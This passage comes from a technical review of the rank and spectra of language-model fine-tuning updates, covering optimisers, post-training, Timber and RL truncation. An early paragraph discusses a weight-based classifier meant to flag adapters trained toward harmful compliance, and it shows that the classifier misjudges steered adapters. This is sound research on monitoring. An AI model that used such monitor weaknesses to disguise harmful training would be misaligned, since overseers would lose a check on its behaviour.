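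Comparing inverted harmlessness with inverted helpfulness is much fairer, since both groups used DPO with the same settings. It also gives the best evidence against dismissing rank measures entirely. In a pilot with four adapters of one kind and two of the other, shape features alone separated the objectives perfectly, while size features did worse than chance. But a random score would rank six adapters perfectly one time in 15, and Paul tried several sets of features. The main experiment had only five test adapters for this comparison, three of one kind and two of the other, and a random score would rank those perfectly one time in ten.

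A separate analysis is harder to attribute to luck. Paul looked for the direction along which the DPO adapters' full updates varied most, and that direction separated the two objectives completely. But the adapters within each group are not independent, because they used the same seed and differed in training length, from 50 to 2,000 steps on 200 examples. At eight examples per step, 2,000 steps are 80 passes over the same data. The groups therefore resemble two training runs saved at various points, and adapters trained on two different samples of harmless text might separate just as well. Training several adapters per objective on separate samples would show whether the classifier depends on the objective or the examples.

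The classifier's score is a similarly coarse guide to harmful behaviour. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, against 11.2% for the healthy ones, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across 24 adapters. However, the score mostly separates healthy adapters from DPO ones. Both DPO groups scored near 0.999, although the inverted-helpfulness adapters complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. When Paul applied the classifier to the steered adapters, all of them scored as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steered adapters no longer produced coherent text, so this is a weak test of other training methods, but it shows how badly such a monitor can fail on an unfamiliar kind of update.

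### How much the model has to change

If the kind of thing a model learns has little effect on the rank, the amount it learns might have more. Iofinova and Alistarh trained 31-million-parameter models on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each fine-tune had to change. They changed one fact, ten facts to the same new value, ten facts to ten different values, or every fact of one type to a single value, which amounts to forgetting that type.

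The single edit's effective rank of under 40 is well below that of noise. A random 256 × 256 matrix would score about 156 if the measure was based on energy. Changing ten facts to the same value raised the rank a lot, especially in the MLP matrices, even though the change seems simple.

The larger edits also involved more training, so these results don't show that rank measures how much a model has learned. The data for ten edits was ten single-edit datasets joined together, and each full fine-tune made one pass, so changing ten facts took about ten times as many steps. Altaf's longer code runs also had a higher stable rank, with no change in the kind of data. Training on a single edit for ten times as many steps would separate the effect of training length from the effect of the number of facts changed.

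Iofinova and Alistarh also varied which of the network's six blocks they trained. For the larger changes, training fewer blocks lowered the rank of the updates, in some cases by a factor of ten. For a single-fact edit, it raised the rank by up to 27%. Training any two blocks was enough for the one-fact and ten-fact edits to succeed, so the same factual change can correspond to updates of very different rank.

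### Adam and Muon

The optimiser shapes the spectrum more directly than the data does, because it converts each gradient into a training step. Papers on optimisers usually call a single step an "update", but $\Delta W$ here is the sum of all steps. Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ and steps along $UV^\top$, which sets all the singular values to about 1. If $M$ has one singular value of 10 and 999 equal to 1, its stable rank is 11, but the stable rank of Muon's step is about 1,000.

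*Musec* (2026) confirms this in small language models. Muon's steps had nearly the maximum entropy effective rank in every type of matrix, while steps from methods that only clip the largest singular values had a much lower one. The large singular values appear to matter most for the weights too. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that evening out only the top singular values was enough to keep the weights' spectrum stable.

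The effect also appears in pretrained weights. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 with each optimiser and found an average stable rank of 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also found more even spectra with Muon, averaged over ten seeds. But the size of the gap depends on the setting. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), the stable rank of the weights collapsed under AdamW in a small language model but not in a comparable image model.

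Flat steps do not guarantee a flat $\Delta W$, because directions that persist from step to step still outgrow those that fluctuate, so the effect on fine-tuning has to be measured. The most relevant evidence comes from LoRA. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with a rank cap of 8 on mathematics, code and general instructions. On all three, the adapter's two factor matrices had stable ranks of about 6 to 7 with Muon and 3 to 5 with Adam. Muon's stable ranks were thus between 1.2 and 2.3 times Adam's. For comparison, the token-matched code update on SmolLM2 had 1.4 times the stable rank of the instruction update.

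These values describe $A$ and $B$ separately, and their product can have a different spectrum. $A$ also starts random, with a stable rank of about 7.3 for an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so a value near 7 may partly reflect the initialisation. Even so, a difference in stable rank between two labs' models could easily come from their optimisers.

Using a second optimiser as a control has a drawback, because most open models were pretrained with Adam or a close relative and respond less well to Muon. In full fine-tuning on mathematics, Qu and colleagues reached 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, and Muon moved the weights 2.4 times as far. Differences between the spectra could therefore reflect how well each model was trained as well as which optimiser was used.

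The scrambled-text result may also depend on the optimiser. Liu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of normal and word-shuffled text, where the only way to predict the shuffled part is to memorise it. Given 128 tokens of a shuffled training sequence, models trained with Muon predicted the next token correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% for AdamW and 33% for plain gradient descent. Altaf used only AdamW, so it is unknown whether scrambled text also gives the most concentrated update under Muon.

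### Thirteen released updates

The controlled runs above all use fairly small models and short training, but released models can show whether the general pattern holds at larger scale. Altaf measured thirteen official updates in models of up to 8 billion parameters and found stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise. The factor of 27 comes from the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B. Without that and the RL stage, where rounding accounts for many of the directions, the largest factor is about 9. Dropping the top direction of each matrix changes little, so single outliers don't cause the gap.

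These releases cannot show what alignment contributes. The instruct versions have stable ranks from 0.039 to 0.280, and the code and mathematics models, at 0.191 to 0.200, fall inside that range. The order is inconsistent even within the Qwen2.5 family, where the coding version has a lower stable rank than the instruct version at 0.5B (0.194 against 0.280) but a much higher one at 1.5B (0.191 against 0.051).

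These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment training. The coding and mathematics versions had far more additional training, and their updates are many times larger. Qwen has not published its training data in full, so outsiders cannot rerun either recipe with different text. Recipes matter even when the base model is the same. The official instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has nearly three times the stable rank of Altaf's own instruction run, and Altaf doesn't know why. OLMo 2 is better suited to a controlled comparison because its post-training data is public. Someone with enough computing power could repeat its SFT stage from the same checkpoint, once with the original data and once with ordinary text.

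## The claim that post-training is superficial because effective rank barely changes

Another argument about alignment compares the rank of the whole weight matrix $W$ before and after post-training, instead of using the rank of the update. In *Timber*, Wu and colleagues compared seven Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, ranging from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with their instruct versions. They computed the entropy effective rank (eRank) of the weight matrices in three randomly chosen layers of each model and found almost identical values before and after post-training. In layer 4 of Qwen3-14B, for example, the key matrix has an eRank of 935 in both versions, rounded up to a whole number. Across all linear layers, eRank averaged about 85% of the maximum.

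Wu and colleagues infer that post-training mostly rearranges directions already in the weights, so that the model keeps its knowledge from pretraining. They present this as new evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The idea is plausible at first sight, because if post-training taught a model much that was new, its weights might well need more dimensions or use the existing ones less evenly.

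Altaf replicated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, where post-training changed the eRank of $W$ by an average of only 0.13% and 0.06%. This is weak evidence that post-training is superficial, because almost any weight update of the same size would change eRank as little.

### Why the eRank of $W$ hardly moves

By Weyl's inequality, an update cannot change any singular value of $W$ by more than $\|\Delta W\|_2$. In the seven base and instruct pairs that Altaf measured, the update was between 1% and 13% as large as the weights. The large singular values of $W$ therefore cannot change much.

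eRank can barely change even when an update greatly strengthens the top direction. Suppose $W$ is the 1,000 × 1,000 example with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, and the update is a tenth as large and lies entirely along the strongest direction. The top singular value rises from 10 to 13.3 and stable rank falls from 11 to 6.6, but eRank falls only from 986 to 978, or 0.8%.

As Altaf points out, the inequality doesn't guarantee a small change, because weak singular values can move a lot relative to their size. Suppose $W$ had 500 singular values equal to 1 and 500 equal to 0. Adding Gaussian noise a tenth as large as $W$ would partly fill the empty directions and raise eRank from 500 to about 590. Pretrained weights have far fewer empty directions, but we would have to measure them to know how much difference that makes.

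### Adding noise of the same size

Altaf therefore replaced each real update with a Gaussian matrix $G$, scaled to the same Frobenius norm:

$$W_{\text{random}} = W + \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|G\|_F}\, G$$

In all seven pairs, both the real and the random updates changed the eRank of $W$ by at most 0.5%. We should therefore expect updates of this size to leave eRank almost unchanged, whatever the model learned.

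Random updates of this size ruin Qwen3-0.6B's performance on GSM8K. Comparing its scores with the changes in eRank shows whether a stable eRank means a model has kept its abilities.

| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K accuracy | Change in eRank of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | none |
| Base model + Gaussian noise, two draws | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base model + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
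| Instruct model (the real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model + Gaussian noise | 11.9% | not reported |

Adding the noise changed eRank by half a percent, but the base model lost nearly all of its ability to solve these problems. Someone who looked only at eRank would have concluded that the noise, too, was superficial.

Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran too long. The noisy base models reached their limit of 256 tokens on 29% to 59% of the problems, compared with 5% for the intact base model. But only 7% to 8% of the answers they finished were correct, compared with 63% for the intact model. The noisy instruct model got 28% of its finished answers right, down from 66%.

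The scores of the base and instruct models are not directly comparable, because each model used its own prompt format. With the base model's prompt, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%. It tended to write long chat-style answers that ran into the token limit, and it lacked post-training's changes to the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token). Of the answers it finished, 42% were correct, so even in an unsuitable format it worked far better than the noisy models.

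Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, would also have been misleading here. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with noise. With the real update it rose further, to 50.1, because an instruct model is no longer good at predicting plain text.

This is one small model and one task, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a stable eRank doesn't imply preserved abilities. The small size of the weight change doesn't show that post-training is superficial either, because the noise changed the weights by exactly the same amount.

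Noise changed eRank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did, depending on the model. On Qwen3-0.6B, the update's directions must explain the difference, because an update with the same singular values but random directions changed eRank nearly as much as Gaussian noise did. Post-training evidently changes $W$ in a structured way, but we can see this from the eRank of $W$ only by comparing the real update with a random one.

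As Altaf also says, none of this shows that post-training is deep. The experiments with very short programs and very small adapters are much better evidence on whether it is deep or shallow.

### Keeping the singular values and changing the vectors

Wu and colleagues' inference about directions has a more basic problem because eRank, like every rank measure, does not depend on the singular vectors, so it can't show whether they stayed the same.

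*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) describes an experiment that separates the effects of singular values and singular vectors. He and Cao replaced the singular values of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's weight matrices with those of the base model, multiplied by a constant. This gives every matrix exactly the base model's eRank. The model scored 85.6% on GSM8K, compared with 85.1% before, though it lost about four points on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA. Most of what post-training contributed to these scores must therefore be in the singular vectors.

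They also did the reverse in the attention matrices, where they kept the instruct model's singular values and input directions but restored the base model's output directions. The eRank of every matrix was again unchanged, this time from the instruct model's value, but the model produced nonsense and scored 0% on all four benchmarks.

He and Cao nevertheless agree with Wu and colleagues that post-training depends on what pretraining built. They found that post-training rotates the input and output directions of each matrix in nearly the same way, and they interpret this as a reorientation of existing knowledge. But a small update of any kind should do roughly this. Write $M = U^\top \Delta W\, V$ for the update in the coordinates of $W$'s singular vectors. To first order, the rotations of the output and input directions differ by

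$$\frac{M_{ij} - M_{ji}}{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}$$

for each pair of directions $i$ and $j$. This is small whenever the update is small compared with both singular values. The rotations themselves have $\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_i^2$ in the denominator, so they can be large when two singular values are close. Noise would therefore also produce large but nearly matching rotations among the stronger directions.

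He and Cao used a separately trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as their comparison. Its weights differ from those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by more than their own size. A random update of the same size as the real one would have been a better control.

### Timber's edit

Wu and colleagues had a practical aim as well. Instruct models usually beat their base models when each gets one try at a problem, but can fall behind when each gets many, apparently because post-training makes answers less varied. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They hoped to recover some variety by moving the instruct model slightly back towards the base, and called the method Timber. For each weight matrix it works as follows:

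1. Subtract the base weights from the instruct weights to get $\Delta W$, and compute its singular value decomposition.
2. Compute the eRank of $\Delta W$ and round it up to a whole number $K$.
3. Keep the strongest $K$ directions as they are, and multiply the remaining singular values by a factor $\lambda$ below 1.
4. Add the edited update back to the base weights.

This uses the eRank of the update, whereas the argument about superficiality was based on the eRank of $W$. Both are high, so the edit is very small. If the 1,000 × 1,000 example were an update, $K$ would be 987, and the edit would shrink 13 directions that hold 1.2% of the energy. For a square matrix of pure noise, $K$ would be about 805 out of 1,000, and the other 195 directions would hold only 0.6%. So the rule leaves around 99% of the energy unchanged whether the update has one dominant direction or no structure.

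Wu and colleagues reported that Timber raised each of the seven models' average scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points across five benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and common sense. Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.3 points, mostly because its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

They chose $\lambda$ for each model from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 by the model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. For every model, the chosen value also has the highest average on the five test benchmarks, though it ties with another value for one model. Complete agreement is surprising when the selection test is so small, and taking the best of three noisy scores would inflate the gains. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.2, the value they recommend, the mean gain over the seven models falls from 0.9 to 0.6 points, and the gain for Qwen3-0.6B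 falls from 1.3 to 0.3.

Another of their experiments suggests how large the noise may be. They tried eight simpler truncations on Qwen3-8B, which kept between 95% and 99.6% of the update's energy. The average scores ranged from 73.8 to 74.6, with no clear relation to the amount kept, and the unedited model scored 74.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that plain truncation is unstable, but random variation between evaluations would produce much the same pattern. Timber's score of 74.8 is only slightly above the range.

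### The retest

Altaf tested Timber on Qwen3-0.6B, where it leaves 98.9% of the update's energy untouched, and compared it with two much larger edits. One also shrinks the weak directions, but uses the stable rank of $\Delta W$ as the cutoff, which leaves only 41.4% of the energy at full strength. Halving the remaining singular values reduces the update's norm to $\sqrt{0.414 + 0.586/4} \approx 0.75$ times its original value. The other edit multiplies the whole update by about 0.75, which gives the same norm but shrinks all directions equally.

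The table shows the changes in points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with 95% intervals. The unedited model scored 62.3% with one try and 85.1% with eight.

| Edit | One try (pass@1) | Eight tries (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) |
| Timber, $\lambda = 0.5$ | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
| Stable-rank cutoff, weak directions halved | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |
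| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |

Timber had no detectable effect, while shrinking all directions helped more than either edit that selected directions. The intervals don't rule out a gain of about half a point, close to the average Wu and colleagues report. Removing Timber's weak directions altogether made no measurable difference to accuracy on the first 300 problems (+0.5, with an interval from −1.3 to +2.3). Removing everything below the stable-rank cutoff, which is most of the update, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

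GSM8K was not one of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks, so Altaf also ran GPQA-Diamond. The three values of $\lambda$ changed accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points, with intervals of about three points either way. The setting that gave Wu and colleagues their five-point gain, $\lambda = 0.8$, raised accuracy by 0.9 points (−2.0 to +3.9).

The two evaluations used different prompts and extracted answers differently. Altaf sampled four answers per question from each edited model and allowed 2,048 tokens, while Wu and colleagues ran three full repeats with up to 8,192. The shorter limit probably doesn't explain the different results, because only 3% to 4% of the answers reached it, with or without Timber, and doubling it for the recommended setting gave a difference of −0.3 points (−3.5 to +3.0). The original gain is also uncertain by several points because it comes from the same 198 questions, so the two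 results don't clearly contradict each other.

GPQA-Diamond is a poor test for this model because the unedited model scores close to chance. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the unedited model scored 23.7% in one evaluation and 25.9% in the other. This makes it hard to tell whether an edit preserves or improves scientific reasoning.

Pass@k has a further problem on these multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random will pick the right option at least once in 16 tries for 99% of them. Wu and colleagues cite a higher pass@k on GPQA-Diamond, with up to 256 answers per question, as part of their evidence for more varied reasoning, but more random answers could also raise pass@k. Their similar result on AIME'24 is more convincing because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to guess. Those runs used Qwen3's thinking mode, in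 which the model reasons at length before answering, while Altaf tested only the non-thinking mode.

Rounding is another reason to doubt the smallest edits. At $\lambda = 0.8$, Timber changes the weights of Qwen3-0.6B by about 0.3% of their size, which is less than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. Altaf found that running the edited model in bf16 introduced an error equal to 16% of the intended change at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 25% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The error should stay about the same size as the edit shrinks, so it would be roughly 60% of the change at $\lambda = 0.8$.

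### Shrinking the whole update

Altaf's best result came from simple scaling, a kind of edit that Wu and colleagues had dismissed, writing that it "often fails". Their evidence was an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. Multiplying the whole update by 0.95 slightly improved the average over their benchmarks, but smaller factors soon made the model worse than the unedited one.

The results on GPQA-Diamond don't settle the disagreement. Shrinking the whole update changed accuracy by −3.1 points (−7.1 to +0.9) and raised pass@4 by 7.5 points (+0.5 to +14.3), as one would expect if the answers had become more random. Altaf also shrank the update more than on GSM8K, to match an edit that multiplied the weak directions by 0.2 instead of 0.5. This implies that the whole update was multiplied by about 0.66 instead of 0.75.

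A much broader study suggests that the effect of scaling depends on the task. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled the updates of 18 instruct models by factors from 0 to 1 in steps of an eighth. They tested the results on 21 language tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The best factor was below 1 for every model, often between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 17 models the scaled version beat both the base and the instruct versions. The largest improvement over both was 2.5 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because they chose the best of nine factors on the same tasks they report.

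The scaled models were usually worse at following instructions. İrsoy and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. For Llama-3.2-1B, the model in Wu and colleagues' scaling experiment, scaling the update by 5/8 raised the average on the 21 tasks from 45.4 to 45.9 but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.9 points. Larger models' updates could be scaled down further before instruction following suffered. For Llama-3 70B, scaling by 5/8 lowered the win rate by at most a relative 1% and raised the task average by a relative 4.9%.

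This could explain much of the disagreement. Instruction following accounts for over a third of Llama-3.2-1B's average score in Wu and colleagues' evaluation, so a loss there could easily outweigh gains elsewhere. Altaf measured only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. A fairer comparison than either paper provides would test Timber and uniform scaling on the same model and benchmarks, with edits of equal size.

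Wu and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Altaf's retest, but five of Timber's six authors had already published a more favourable view of simple scaling a year earlier. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), they mixed two post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \lambda W_{\text{thinking}} + (1-\lambda) W_{\text{instruct}}$$

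With $\lambda = 0.8$, the mixture matched the thinking model on AIME'25 (80.5% against 80.4%) while generating 23% fewer tokens. More elaborate methods of merging the two models reached at most 69.6%, but they used settings from earlier work, while the simple mixture benefited from a sweep over $\lambda$.

Both endpoints of this mixture are post-trained models, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier warning about moving an instruct model towards its base. But a simple mixture can do much worse than either endpoint at some settings. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it scored 70% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, compared with 84% for the instruct model and 87% for the thinking model.

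## Reinforcement learning updates: nearly full rank or rank one

Timber leaves about 99% of an update's energy in place. By contrast, Cai and colleagues kept only one direction per matrix in updates from reinforcement learning (RL), and found that the model still solved mathematics problems about as well as the fully trained one. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues had found that RL updates use over 99% of the available directions. Each of these results is narrower than it first appears.

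### What a count near 100% can show

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the ranks of the update matrices in four released models. GRPO and PRIME are reinforcement learning methods. KTO, like DPO, learns from preferences, but uses single answers marked good or bad.

| Model | Method | Mean rank, % of maximum | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 99.8 | 81.4% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | 99.5 | 77.0% |
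| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 99.4 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 99.2 | 81.2% |

Random matrices score just as high. With the 1% cutoff, Altaf's noise baseline averaged 99.6%. With PyTorch's default cutoff in fp32, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives 99.94% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues state no cutoff, but with either of these cutoffs, their result shows only that the update isn't confined to a few directions the way a LoRA update is.

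We should expect such sparse updates to have full rank, even without bf16 rounding, because sparse random matrices have full rank unless they are extremely sparse. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries in random positions, about ten per row are enough. An update that changes 18.6% of the weights, like the one in Tülu 3, has about 760 per row.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, this time training only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals (41.9 against 40.3 on average for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME), and their weights matched the originals in 94.0% of cases for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this match is automatic, because the frozen weights could not differ. If these runs were as sparse as the released models, only about two thirds of the trainable weights matched for DPO and three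 fifths for PRIME. Training only those weights was still enough to reach the original scores. However, Adewuyi and colleagues got similar results by training a random 1% of the weights, so the ones that RL changed may not be special.

### A ratio of scores

The 99.17% that Cai and colleagues report is an average "relative accuracy", the truncated model's score divided by the fully trained model's. Their abstract describes it as a share of the performance gain, but relative accuracy also counts the many problems that the base model can already solve.

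Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, give before-and-after scores that show how much this matters. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 73.9% to 88.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The untouched base model therefore has a relative accuracy of 84%. If $R$ is the relative accuracy and $S$ the score, then

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{R\,S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

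For this model, a relative accuracy of 99.17% would mean that truncation kept 95% of the gain, and a relative accuracy of 95% would mean that it kept only 70%.

The main finding holds under the stricter measure. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which raised its MATH score from 62.0% to 76.2%. A version with only the top direction of each matrix's update scored 75.8%, keeping 97% of the gain.

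Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests why one direction can produce so much of the gain from training. They had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of each of the truncated model's answers, roughly the opening sentence, and it came close to the fully trained model's performance. Much of the gain evidently comes from starting an answer in the right way, which the base model can do but often doesn't. This fits the success of RL with only thirteen trainable parameters. It also means that the truncation test used a behaviour that is unusually easy to bring out.

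### Enlarging the direction

The truncated models that Cai and colleagues tested contain the top direction enlarged to the Frobenius norm of the whole update. The factor is

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1} = \sqrt{\text{sr}},$$

the square root of the update's stable rank. With a stable rank of 45, the test model contains the top direction at 6.7 times its trained strength.

Cai and colleagues report that the top direction accounts for 19.3% of the DAPO update's norm. If this is a share of the norm, as they say, the stable rank is about 27 and the factor about 5.2. If it is a share of the energy, they are about 5 and 2.3. Ji and colleagues measured a median energy share of 18% in a similar model trained with a similar method, which favours the second reading. (These conversions are approximate, because the 19.3% is an average over matrices.)

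The enlargement changes what the test can show. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the top direction at its original strength is the best rank-one approximation of the update. The enlarged version has a squared error of

$$\|\Delta W - \alpha\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top\|_F^2 = \Big(\|\Delta W\|_F - \sigma_1\Big)^2 + \sum_{i \ge 2}\sigma_i^2 = 2\big(1 - \sqrt{p_1}\big)\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2 ,$$

where $p_1$ is the top direction's share of the energy. With $p_1 = 18\%$ the error is 115% of the update's energy. Leaving the update out altogether gives an error of 100%. Whenever the top direction holds less than a quarter of the energy, then, the enlarged version is further from the trained weights than the base model is. It works because it is a different update that also produces the behaviour.

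Cai and colleagues varied the direction's strength and found that performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm. The trained strength is 0.19 or 0.44 on this scale, depending on how one reads the 19.3%, both below the peak. Ye and colleagues, who use the same procedure, say that the direction would be too weak to have an effect if it were not enlarged.

The factor also differs between matrices and is largest where the update is least concentrated, reaching 32 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise. Rescaling therefore amplifies the strongest noise direction most in matrices whose updates contain nothing useful. Reporting the unscaled result as well would show how much the finding depends on rescaling.

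### Random directions of equal size

Enlarging a direction might help only because it disturbs the model, for instance by shifting it away from short answers. Using a random direction of the same size would test this, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report that control. Cai and colleagues did test other single directions from the same update. The top one worked best, and performance fell gradually as the singular value decreased, but several other strong directions also contributed substantially.

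Ji and colleagues ran the random control in a different setting. They added parts of the language model's RL update to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that also processes images, at 5% of full strength. The table shows scores on 1,000 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images.

| Part of the RL update | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7 |
| Whole update | 76.7 |
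| Top direction, original size | 75.2 |
| Top direction, enlarged | 81.0 |
| Random direction, enlarged (mean of ten) | 74.1 |
| Weakest direction, enlarged | 73.1 |

In every row, including the first, the model is also moved 5% of the way towards the language model's weights before RL. The unmodified image model scored 75.0.

Random directions hurt slightly while the top direction helped a lot, so the choice of direction clearly matters. The standard deviation across the ten random draws was 0.45 points. But 5% is a small change, and the model that received it is not the one that RL trained. Adding a random direction at full size to the original model would test the claim by Cai and colleagues more directly.

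The controls also show that the enlargement matters as much as the direction. At its original size, the top direction added half a point. Choosing a single larger multiplier for all matrices raised the score to 78.5, compared with 81.0 for a separate multiplier for each matrix. Keeping more directions at the same total norm gradually lowered the score, to 78.3 with sixteen directions.

A truncation test can show that one part of an update is sufficient for a behaviour, but other parts may be sufficient too, so the test doesn't show that the behaviour is located in that part. For example, *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (Zhilong Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects RL updates onto the singular directions of the base model's weights instead of selecting the update's own strongest directions. It reports keeping over 99% of post-training performance with as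 little as 0.58% of the parameters, though the 99% also appears to be a ratio of scores.

### Whether one direction is enough only for RL

Cai and colleagues conclude that dominance by one direction is characteristic of RL, because the same truncation failed for SFT and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). The table below combines two of their results. Its last two columns give relative accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the answers and learns from the teacher model's score for each token.

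| Method | Average norm of the update | Top direction's share | Score with one direction | Score with the top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% | 93% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 47% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23% |

The score with one direction falls with every increase in update size. It is less closely related to concentration, since ordinary distillation has the second most concentrated update by the top direction's share, yet truncation works worst there. Five rows can't prove that size is the cause, because the methods also differ in their data and sometimes in their base models, but the comparison doesn't support a special role for RL either.

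The enlarged SFT direction appears to have damaged the model rather than just failed to improve it. A relative accuracy of 2.5% means a true accuracy of at most 2.5%, while Wei and colleagues measured 73.9% on MATH for the same base model without any fine-tuning. Damage is unsurprising because the direction's norm is about a thousand times that of the RL update. A fair comparison would shrink the SFT direction and test it over a range of sizes, as Cai and colleagues did for RL.

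The last column is harder to explain, because the SFT model lost more than half its score when only the weakest tenth of the directions was dropped. That cut removes at most a few percent of the energy, even from pure noise, and needs almost no rescaling. Altaf removed about 1% of the energy from an official instruct model's update with no measurable loss, and Abro and Tahir's models kept 97% of their scores after much harsher cuts. One possible cause is the embeddings, which shift much more in SFT and distillation than in RL, according to Cai and colleagues. If the truncated models kept the base model's embeddings, they would have lost part of their training for a reason unrelated to rank.

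In an appendix, Cai and colleagues weaken the claim that only RL has this structure by describing the DPO and on-policy distillation updates as clearly low-rank too. Measured by the top direction's share, however, both are less concentrated than the update from ordinary distillation, which the main text says has no such structure. Cai and colleagues attribute the low rank partly to training on the model's own answers and partly to safeguards, such as a penalty, that keep the model close to its starting point. Their DAPO runs had no such penalty and still produced the most concentrated updates, so the penalty can't be essential.

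In the image-model experiments, Ji and colleagues also tried updates from other kinds of training. The enlarged top direction beat the whole update on MathVista for all four methods, by 4.3 points for RL, 2.6 for on-policy distillation, 1.2 for ordinary distillation and 0.9 for SFT.

Gradients provide better evidence of an effect specific to RL. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and measured the gradient at each step. Its strict rank was almost always full, but its energy became concentrated in fewer directions as training went on. This concentration did not occur in SFT, and most of it disappeared when they replaced only the reward with a random one.

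That is a well-matched control, but a more mundane mechanism could produce the same pattern. GRPO compares several answers to each problem, and a problem adds nothing to the gradient if its answers are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it may answer more problems correctly every time, so fewer answers contribute to the gradient. A sum over fewer answers tends to have fewer strong directions. With a random reward, the number of contributing answers would stay about the same. Counting those answers at each step would test this explanation. The result also concerns single gradients, whereas $\Delta W$ is the sum of many steps, each of which the optimiser has reshaped.

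### What one direction loses

Ye and colleagues looked at the spectra of RL updates and at abilities other than mathematics. They found one notably large singular value, and the singular values fell quickly at first and then declined almost linearly over a long range. The weaker directions together held most of the energy, and the effective rank remained substantial.

They then kept only the enlarged top direction of five models' updates. IF-Eval tests instruction following, MMLU tests knowledge, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with more reasoning, and SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safety. Each cell shows the score before and after truncation.

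| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
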